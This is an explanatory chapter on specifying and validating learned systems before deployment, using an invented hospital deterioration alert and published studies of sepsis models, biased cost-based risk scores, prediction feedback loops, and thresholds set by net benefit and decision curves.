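# Specifying and validating machine learning systems before deployment

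## What has to be settled before a learned system is used

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes largely from a model fitted to data, together with the rules, people and equipment around that model. Hospitals use learned systems to spot patients who are getting worse, banks to decide who gets a loan, carmakers to detect pedestrians, and many people to draft and summarise text. According to ASTP, the US federal office for health information technology, 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI integrated with their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Not all of these hospitals checked their tools. Healthcare Dive reported from the same figures that 82% evaluated them for accuracy and 74% for bias.

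A learned system has to be specified and validated before it is used. Specification means writing down what the system is for, who will use it and where, and what counts as acceptable behaviour. Validation means gathering evidence that the system does what its users need in that setting. Engineers did both long before machine learning, but they could start from a program in which programmers had decided, line by line, what it should do. With learned systems, problems arise at more stages of the work. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) reviewed published accounts of such systems in practice and found difficulties at every stage, from collecting the data to updating the system after deployment.

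### Programmed and learned software

Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) illustrates what testers ordinarily mean by "correct" with a function that returns the date after a given date. Its programmer can state the right answer for every input, which is the next day in the Gregorian calendar. One wrong date is a bug, and nobody would accept a function that gets 99% of dates right. A correct function might still be useless to a customer who wanted the Hebrew calendar. Software engineers therefore separate verification, which checks whether a program matches its specification, from validation, which checks whether it is what the customer needs.

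Nobody can write the equivalent rule for finding cancer in an image, which is why developers use machine learning. The quantity the model is to predict is called the target. Developers collect past cases, each with inputs, such as the image, and a label, which is the recorded value of the target. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimize a loss function, which measures how far the predictions fall from the labels. The resulting model runs like any other program and usually gives the same output for the same input, but no line of its code specifies what it should do, and one wrong output does not show that it is broken. Kästner concludes that evaluating a model is a matter of validation, because it has no correctness to verify and people must judge how well it fits its purpose.

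The data can be treated as the specification, but it is one that nobody has read, and the gaps and errors in the records go into the model along with the intentions. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) comes close to this view when it says that the data "encode the requirements". *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), written at the car-parts maker DENSO, proposes specifying the test cases. For a detector in a car, these might be 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, with separate error rates required in each condition. Such a document does not define what a pedestrian looks like, but it sets out where the model has to work and how often it may fail, in terms that people can debate.

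### A hospital alert in numbers

In an invented example, hospital A has built a model that flags inpatients likely to deteriorate within 24 hours, and hospital B wants to use it. The target is deterioration within 24 hours, and the label for each case is yes or no, according to A's records. The model gives each patient a predicted probability, such as 0.12, and the system alerts a nurse when that probability exceeds a threshold, which somebody has to choose.

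In A's (invented) test there were 10,000 admissions, and 500 of them contained a deterioration. The 5% rate is realistic: *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* gives 5,114 deterioration events in 111,346 real hospitalizations, or 4.6%. The results at A were these:

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 1,425 | 1,825 |
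| No alert | 100 | 8,075 | 8,175 |
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients that the alert catches (400 of 500, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of other patients for whom it fires (1,425 of 9,500, or 15%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (400 of 1,825, or 22%). Even with a false positive rate of 15%, nurses get between three and four false alarms for every real one, because stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones nineteen to one.

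Accuracy, the share of all cases the system gets right, is close to worthless for an outcome this rare. A system that never alerted anyone would score 95%, higher than the alert's score of about 85%.

Lowering the threshold catches more deteriorating patients but also sets off more false alarms. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance over every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated got a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Suppose two patients who deteriorated had predictions of 0.30 and 0.10, and three who did not had 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. There are six ways to pair a patient from the first group with one from the second, and in five of them the patient who deteriorated had the higher prediction, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1.

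AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every prediction would leave it unchanged but ruin calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. AUC also gives weight to thresholds that would be unworkable on any ward. To choose one threshold, the hospital has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more patient. A measure called net benefit includes this trade-off.

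All of these figures depend on what one counts. A hospital alert typically recalculates its score many times during a stay, so evaluators can count either stays or predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both for the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis (organ failure caused by infection). They studied 31,951 hospitalizations around Boston. When they counted each hospitalization once, by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. Assessing the predictions hour by hour lowered the AUC to 0.62 and raised the false alerts to 24 for every true one.

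Part of that gap arises because, for patients who developed sepsis, the first count uses only the eight hours before onset and so leaves out any earlier false alarms. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences, but Tuttle and colleagues do not treat it as the true one because it also depends on choices about time windows. Developers can publish both counts, as *P-WIN deployment* does for an alert in a children's intensive care unit. The invented figures for hospital A count each admission once, which is the more favorable method.

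### What a held-out score leaves open

A sufficiently flexible model can memorise its training cases, so developers evaluate it on other cases. They usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to compare versions and choose settings, and hold back the test data until the end. Ideally they use the test data only once, because repeatedly picking the version that does best on a set gradually tunes the model to that set.

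The term "validation data" causes confusion. Ashmore and colleagues point out that validation in machine learning can mean the development team's own repeated checks during training, whereas in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A hospital that reads "validated" in a vendor's brochure should ask which kind of validation took place.

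If the developers split the data at random, the three parts resemble one another. A good test score then shows that the model works on more data of the same kind, such as records from the same hospital, made with the same equipment and record-keeping habits. Kuwajima and colleagues say that the relation between those data and the cases the model will be used on is either unknown or assumed without being stated. A mismatch between the two is called distribution shift. The problem is different for large language models, which are trained on so much text that it is hard to say what would count as unfamiliar.

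Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) describes experiments in which standard validation did not determine how models would perform on images from a new type of camera or across patients' skin types. The researchers trained models for eye images and for photographs of skin conditions, validating them only on randomly held-out data. They trained several eye models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. They ran a similar test of the skin models across patients' skin types. These were image models of their time, but the reasoning is general. If every training picture comes from one kind of camera, a score on more such pictures cannot distinguish a model that relies on the eye from one that relies partly on the camera.

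*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to hospital B's position. It followed the same Epic model through 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100 across the four systems. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters were sepsis cases.

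The ranking of sites also changed with the measure. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, compared with 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University in Portland, but a smaller share of its flagged encounters involved sepsis (20%, compared with 26% in Portland). This is largely because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Portland encounters. Positive predictive value depends on both the model and the population, so hospital B cannot assume that A's 22%, or A's threshold, will suit its own patients. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to run their own validation.

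### Assumptions, behaviour and requirements

Even a perfect forecast of the alert's sensitivity at B would not establish that the alert is worth having there. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what people need from a system, offers a way to identify what else must be established. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates this with a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The controlling software cannot detect entries, but it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Two facts about the turnstile connect the software to the requirement: nobody enters without first pushing the barrier, and a locked barrier does not move. Given those facts, software that never allows more pushes than coins meets the requirement. If visitors can climb over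 the barrier, the zoo loses money even though the software works as specified.

Assumptions about the world (D, for domain) and the behaviour of the system (S) must together guarantee the requirement (R), which is written D, S ⊨ R. Jackson and Zave call S the specification, a narrower sense of the word than the full written statement of purpose, users, setting and acceptable behaviour. R concerns the world outside the machine, and Zave later said that "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

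People have died when only D was wrong. The textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements* recounts the crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904 at Warsaw in 1993. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing, and the requirement that they must not engage in the air was sound. The software treated the aircraft as on the ground if each landing gear bore at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. On a wet runway in strong wind, the wheels slid without turning fast enough, and one landing gear carried too little weight. The software, working as specified, therefore blocked the reversers for several seconds after the aircraft landed, and the aircraft overran the runway.

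A learned system needs assumptions of this sort about its training data as well as about its inputs in use. The same chapter describes a hypothetical smartwatch that detects falls. A wearer falls, is embarrassed, and presses the button to say nothing happened. The watch records a false alarm, and the next version of the model trains on a wrong label.

A learned system also cannot come with a guarantee as strict as the turnstile's. The alert at A misses one deteriorating patient in five. Either the requirement has to allow for a rate of misses, or something else in the hospital, such as regular rounds, has to catch the patients the alert misses.

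In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) applied the relation to automated braking in a driving simulator. Their car used a learned pedestrian detector and an ordinary program that braked when the detector's confidence was high enough. With weather and clothing held fixed, detection of adults was fairly stable, but the car consistently failed to brake for children. A larger detector scored 17% better on the standard accuracy measure but took 28% longer to process each image, and the car still braked too late at short distances. Programming the car to start braking gently at 30% confidence, without changing the model, worked better. It reduced collisions with children from every run to 2 runs in 25. The simulations were few and involved a single learned component, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold on real roads. But they do show that a model can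 become more accurate while the system that uses it still fails.

Bennaceur and colleagues treat each failure as a reason to change the system's behaviour, the stated conditions of use, or the requirement itself. Any of these changes can be legitimate. It is reasonable to exclude extreme fog from the conditions of use, for example, but it would be absurd to exclude children. But weakening the requirement is often the easiest way to make a failing system pass, so it matters who has the authority to do it.

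For the invented alert, the requirement might be that deteriorating patients get help sooner, without so many false alarms that nurses stop responding. The system's behaviour is to send an alert whenever the predicted probability passes the threshold. That behaviour meets the requirement only under many assumptions, some easy to overlook: staff enter observations promptly, somebody free to act sees the alert, early action helps, and B's patients and records resemble A's. If the night staff see each alert two hours late, the model could reproduce its 80% sensitivity at B and still help nobody.

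Each task before deployment helps establish part of this relation. Writing down the intended use states the requirement, and choosing the target ties the model's behaviour to it. A utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome of each decision, defines "acceptable" numerically by weighing a missed patient against a false alarm. Examining incentives shows whose requirement it is, since the vendor, managers, nurses and patients may want different things from the same alert. Data provenance, the record of where the data came from and what people did to them, reveals the assumptions built in at A, and a check for distribution shift tests whether they hold at B. Performance tests provide evidence about behaviour, and also about some of the assumptions if they use B's own cases. Listing failure modes, the distinct ways the system can go wrong, means working backwards from a harmed patient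 to the assumption or behaviour that would have had to fail. Whoever decides on deployment must then judge, within the law, whether the assumptions and behaviour together meet the requirement well enough at hospital B.

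## Writing down the intended use and choosing what to predict

Hospital B cannot judge whether the alert meets its requirement until somebody has written that requirement down in a statement of intended use. The statement sets out which patients the system covers and where, who receives the output and when, what that person then does, what would happen without the system, and which uses are off limits. It also limits the developers' choice of prediction target, because the prediction has to help with the action the hospital plans to take.

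### A statement that evidence could contradict

A vague statement for the invented alert might read, "The system uses AI to identify patients at risk and support clinical staff." Nothing that happened at B could show this to be false. The version below, also invented, could be proved wrong in several ways.

| | Vague | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients at risk | Adults on B's general wards |
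| Setting | The hospital | Wards where staff chart observations electronically, excluding intensive care |
| User | Clinical staff | The nurse in charge of the shift |
| Moment of use | Early | Whenever staff enter new observations, to predict the next 24 hours |
| Action | Supports decisions | The nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes and decides whether to call a doctor |
| Without the system | Not stated | Nurses check patients on regular rounds and call a doctor when worried |
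| Excluded uses | Not stated | Children; patients receiving only end-of-life care; decisions to discharge a patient or refuse intensive care |

People tend to leave out the last two rows, current care and exclusions. Without a description of current care, nobody can tell how much the alert adds. Catching 80% of deteriorating patients adds little if the nurses had already noticed most of them. The exclusions matter because staff will find other uses for a risk score. They might take a low score as a reason to send somebody home, although every patient in A's data was in hospital and under care.

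*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, an alert system whose use was specified in detail. It runs every hour on a 78-bed general medicine ward in Toronto. When a patient becomes high-risk, it pages the ward's doctors and the nurse in charge, then sends no further page about that patient for 48 hours. After an alert, staff should measure vital signs every four hours. Specifying this action let the team check how often staff took it, which was after an average of 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% about a year later.

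Clinicians had also told the developers that they would accept two false alerts for each true one. The developers aimed somewhat higher, setting the threshold so that 40% of alerted stays would be true positives. In use, 27% were, or nearly three false alerts for each true one. The team could see this shortfall only because it had set a target beforehand.

Model cards and datasheets, in which developers describe a model or a dataset, may already contain some of the material for a statement of intended use. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, searched 20 of these documents, more than 1,200 sentences in all, for content that engineers could turn into requirements. They counted intended uses, limits and measurable performance, but not aspirations or general remarks about machine learning. They found plenty of usable content, along with repetition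 and uneven detail. They had deliberately looked for good examples, so a hospital will probably find less in an ordinary vendor's documents.

Peng and colleagues then rewrote the material in standard templates. One of these, EARS, produces testable requirements that tie a trigger to a response: "When a patient's predicted probability exceeds the threshold, the system shall page the nurse in charge."

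### From what matters to what the records hold

To choose a target, the developers should first name what matters without thinking about the data. For the alert, this is whether a patient would benefit from earlier attention. Next they list what the records hold, such as transfers to intensive care and deaths, with their times. Then they look for patients who would fall on different sides of the two definitions. Suppose hospital A labelled a stay as a deterioration if the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care. The label would be wrong for the alert's purpose in cases like these:

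- A patient gets much worse, but intensive care has no free bed, so the records show no transfer.
- A nurse spots trouble early and treats it, and the patient recovers. The label is "no", although this is exactly the kind of patient the alert should find.
- A patient receiving end-of-life care dies as expected. The label is "yes", but an alert would have had nothing to offer.

The definition of the outcome also affects the test results. In CHARTwatch's test data, 17% of the stays with an alert ended in death or a transfer to intensive care. When Pou-Prom and colleagues also counted moves to palliative care and to a small unit for sicker patients, the share rose to 31%, with no change to the model or its alerts.

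Another common choice of label is a clinician's judgment, such as a radiologist's reading of an X-ray. In *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*, Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024) object that this treats current practice as the truth, so a model can't improve on it. They give the example of a knee X-ray model that researchers trained to predict the pain patients reported instead of the usual label, the arthritis a radiologist saw. The change reduced racial disparities in how the X-rays were assessed. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend predicting outcomes that patients care about, such as pain, or objective ones, such as death. But objective outcomes also have problems, as the pneumonia case below shows.

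### When cost stood in for need

A well-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American programs that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product.

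The programs were meant for the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need for care. The developers then used cost to represent need, so the model predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse-controlled diabetes than White patients with the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer cut-off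 by replacing healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The model was nevertheless good at predicting cost. It did not use race as an input, and Black and White patients with the same score cost about the same. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to getting care, discrimination, and mistrust of the health system as likely reasons. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were. Testing the model on held-out data would not have revealed this, since the held-out labels were also costs.

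To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients and changed only what each one predicted. These were the results for the patients each model placed in its top 3%:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
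| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, and none did very badly on the others. A developer could have defended any of the three, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

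The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. Among them, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label combining predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to build on this in later versions. The 84% describes the predictions and does not measure how many more patients got help.

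### Outcomes that treatment has already changed

Even a correctly recorded outcome that everybody cares about can be the wrong target. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) discusses a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. It rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. They had died less often because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and had treated them intensively. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home would have deprived patients with asthma of the care that had kept them alive.

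The labels correctly recorded who died under the care patients actually received, but the decision depended on who would die without hospital care. Estimating who would die without that care is what statisticians call prediction under intervention. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach where it is feasible, ideally with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, it requires the strong assumption that the data include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

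The invented alert has the same weakness. If A's nurses watch patients closely after surgery and treat problems early, few will have a recorded deterioration, so the model will tend to give such patients low probabilities. At B, where nurses may watch these patients less closely, the alert could miss those who need it most.

### Predictions that change what happens

After deployment, a model's predictions affect treatment, and so affect the outcomes that people later use to evaluate it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest,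 who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

An accuracy check would miss this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Among those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. When everyone is treated, the model's AUC is 0.60 (counting ties as half). Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, all from the group the model had rated as less likely to survive, yet the AUC rises to 0.71.

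van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group does worse than under the old policy. They prove that a model can be both. The proof covers a simple setting, in which the model adds one yes-or-no feature and the hospital had previously treated either everyone or no one. Real policies are messier, so the result gives no estimate of how often this happens. But the example needs no unusual assumptions.

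The opposite can happen when staff give extra help to high-risk patients, as with the alert. If a nurse acts on a correct warning and the patient stays well, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Balcarcel and colleagues describe this effect in a model that predicts septic shock and point out that the most successful interventions may make a model look least accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in their setting, that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have improved treatment, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference.

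Retraining can make a harmful loop worse. In another hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts that a transplant patient with failing lungs has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital uses its blood-oxygenating machine only for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient does not get it, and dies. After more such deaths, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival for similar patients.

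Hospital B must therefore decide what staff will do with a prediction before it accepts a prediction target. It must also plan to measure patient outcomes, because the model's accuracy could rise or fall after launch for either good or bad reasons.

### Whether to predict at all

For some decisions, it may be best not to predict anything. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them on that basis. One example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will re-offend. They argue that such systems share flaws that are hard to fix technically. The target differs from what decision-makers care about, the population shifts, people have little means of contesting a prediction, and they can game the inputs. Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws negate the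 accuracy, fairness and efficiency claimed for such systems. They conclude that any such system should be treated as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws, and they provide 27 questions for checking this.

The usual reply is that somebody has to make the decision anyway, and that human judges have many of the same flaws. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) recounts how Kleinberg and colleagues used bail decisions to argue that statistical prediction could greatly improve on human decisions. They compared such problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires knowing whether it will rain but not why. A 2006 meta-analysis of 56 years of research, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, also found statistical prediction somewhat more accurate on average than clinicians' judgment.

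The reply is right that a flawed system can still be better than current practice, which is one reason the statement has a "without the system" row. But comparing accuracy doesn't test whether the target is the right one. If arrests stand in for crimes, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, an algorithm can predict arrests better than a judge without being any fairer. The umbrella analogy also fails where the decision affects the outcome. Unlike carrying an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather, jailing a defendant changes what that person can do. The choice is also rarely just between an algorithm and a judge, since a court worried about missed hearings could send everyone a reminder.

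Developers have usually treated these systems as prediction problems. A later paper by Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), whose co-authors include all four critics, argues for treating them as interventions and studying their effects, which is close to what van Amsterdam and colleagues want in medicine. Other work has tested or disputed narrower objections. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that relying on predictions about people does not by itself deny their agency. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, found no sign that arbitrary modelling choices systematically determined applicants' outcomes. The paper says this leaves the broader critique unanswered.

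The hospital alert also predicts individuals' futures, but the case against it is much weaker because the alert directs extra attention to a patient, and a nurse can check it at the bedside within minutes. Using the same score to refuse someone intensive care would be far harder to defend, so the statement rules out that use.

### Revising the specification after a failure

Even a careful statement of intended use will contain errors. In their braking study, Bennaceur and colleagues demonstrate REAL, a framework for using failures to correct them. Developers systematically vary the conditions to find cases where the system breaks a requirement. They discard failures outside the intended conditions of use, group the rest by cause, decide what to change, and test again.

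In the simulator, 50% fog fell within the intended conditions, so missing a child in it counted as a real failure. Changing the model and its thresholds reduced the number of missed children but increased needless braking. Later, retraining the detector on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians ended the collisions in normal weather, and the car began braking successfully in the fog. Retraining on only 50 examples of failures achieved almost nothing. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that the process always converges, because each repair can introduce new failures.

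For the invented alert, the same process would distinguish failures that look alike on a ward. If alerts keep firing for patients receiving end-of-life care, the system is not applying its exclusions, and B has to correct how it selects patients. If the alert misses patients after surgery because A's nurses used to rescue them, the label needs revising. If nurses arrive within 30 minutes but can do nothing until a doctor comes, the action in the statement is wrong, and a better model would not help.

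The CHARTwatch team made a revision of this kind in March 2022, because a small number of patients were setting off very many alerts. The team began silencing pages after a patient's fifth, while still showing the patient as high-risk elsewhere. This spared staff repeated pages, but a patient who recovers and then worsens again late in a long stay may no longer trigger one.

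## Setting the utility function

The statement of intended use for the hypothetical alert specifies what the nurse should do after an alert, but not how likely deterioration has to be before the system sends one. That threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a deteriorating patient compared with sending a nurse to one who is fine. Patient records alone are not enough to make that comparison, so the hospital makes a judgment and expresses it in the utility function.

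### From costs to a threshold

The alert involves two decisions and two outcomes, so its utility function has four values to set. It is simplest to write them as costs, each relative to the correct decision for the same patient:

| | Patient deteriorates | Patient stays stable |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0 | C_false |
| No alert | C_miss | 0 |

The zero in the top row is a baseline that stands for whatever harm a patient suffers even with an alert. Some will die despite prompt help. C_miss is only the extra harm that follows when no alert goes out, so it is smaller if help would usually have come too late anyway.

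Suppose a patient's probability of deteriorating is p. An alert is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Alerting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss, which rearranges to:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alert, t is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so the formula doesn't require putting a dollar value on a death.

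*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a real model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. It scores each outcome by the rough percentage of patients who would die or suffer severe harm: 95 for an undetected cancer, 15 for a detected one, 5 for unneeded surgery and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Detecting a cancer therefore reduces harm by 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. At that threshold the model caught 98% of cancers and correctly cleared 61% of benign tumours. Minimising the number of errors, which treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unneeded operation, gave a threshold of 31% in the same data, and there the model caught only 88% of cancers.

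The value of a correct alert also depends on how well the response works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth giving to patients whose risk is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it were twice as effective, the threshold would fall to 5%. Likewise, hospital B should set a higher threshold than A if its nurses can do less for the patients they find.

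The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how bad an existing threshold implies a false alert is relative to a miss. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a deterioration alert whose developers had fixed the threshold at 0.72 without deriving it from anything. If the probabilities are calibrated, that choice makes sense only if a false alert is about 2.6 times as bad as a miss. At that threshold, the alert caught 13% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated. The developers then lowered the threshold to 0.153, the value that maximised F1, a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. This was an improvement, but F1 doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is either.

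### Net benefit

The same costs can be used to judge whether the alert does any good overall. Net benefit counts true positives and subtracts false positives at the exchange rate the threshold implies, per case assessed:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and n is the number of cases. The factor t/(1 − t) equals C_false/C_miss, so at a threshold of 0.10 each false positive subtracts one ninth of what a true positive adds.

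In hospital A's invented test at that threshold, 10,000 admissions produced 400 true alerts and 1,425 false ones, for a net benefit of 0.0400 − 0.1425/9 = 0.0242. Never alerting has a net benefit of 0. Alerting for everyone would catch all 500 deteriorating patients but set off 9,500 false alerts, for a net benefit of 0.0500 − 0.9500/9 = −0.0556. The alert is therefore better than either policy. Per 10,000 admissions, it is worth as much as finding 242 deteriorating patients with no false alerts, whereas a perfect system would find all 500.

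Accuracy is the special case in which false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, illustrate how odd this can be with prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer may kill, while a false positive may lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, including the large general conference ICML. AUC was more common at the third, which focuses on health.

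### Decision curves and their critics

Doctors and patients disagree about how harmful a false positive is relative to a missed case, so one threshold is rarely enough to judge a model. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed plotting a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everybody and of treating nobody. Changing the threshold changes both the cut-off for treatment and the weight on false positives. The method needs only the data used to test the model, whereas a full decision analysis needs separate information on costs and outcomes.

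Vickers and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical group of men who have raised levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One in ten has a high-grade cancer, and doctors usually biopsy all the men in the group. A model that predicts high-grade cancer has the highest net benefit unless the threshold is below 2% or 3%. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to sparing about 40 men in 100 an unnecessary biopsy without missing any high-grade cancers. They stop the plot at 20% because they think no reasonable doctor or patient would insist on a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

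Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, objected that the size of the net benefit depends on which outcome counts as positive. At hospital A, one could instead count stable patients correctly left alone and subtract nine for every miss. The alert would then score 0.8075 − 9 × 0.0100 = 0.7175, and never alerting would score 0.9500 − 9 × 0.0500 = 0.5000. The gap of 0.2175 looks much larger than 0.0242, but it is the same gap in different units, since 0.2175 / 9 = 0.0242. The choice of policy does not change, but a percentage improvement, or a net benefit published without its unit, can mislead.

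Comparing different points along the same curve is a more serious problem. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows that net benefit gives a true positive the same value at every threshold. In practice, that value often changes with the threshold. An older man may want a higher threshold for a prostate biopsy partly because he has fewer years of life to gain from finding a cancer. If the curves show that one model is better at a 5% threshold and another at 20%, someone has to decide how much each threshold matters before choosing between the models.

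A related dispute concerns the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The score averages the harm from errors over every possible ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alert. Supporters of decision curves objected that this includes ratios no clinician would take seriously. Flores and colleagues agree and propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as thresholds from 5% to 20%. For the alert, this would cover anyone who thinks a miss is between 4 and 19 times as bad as a false alert. This seems a good compromise for a developer who has to pick a model before knowing which hospitals will use it.

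Both methods set the threshold as if the model's probabilities were right. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a second curve showing the highest net benefit the model could reach if its probabilities were recalibrated. A large gap between the two curves means the hospital should recalibrate the model before looking for a better one. The decision curve also depends on the mix of patients. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* (2025) warns that its own curve is too favorable because a third of its patients had sepsis, compared with 5% to 15% in a real emergency department.

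Many published curves also lack confidence intervals, and Hospital B should ask for them. Vickers and colleagues defend the omission with the example of someone hurrying home who can take either of two buses. If one route has averaged 30 minutes and the other 35, it makes sense to take the faster one even if the difference is not statistically significant. But choosing the faster bus takes no extra effort, whereas a hospital has to pay for an alert, install it and train staff, and it can often wait for more data. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that a basic decision analysis leaves out this time and trouble, and that confidence intervals can help decide whether more research is needed.

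### Where the costs enter

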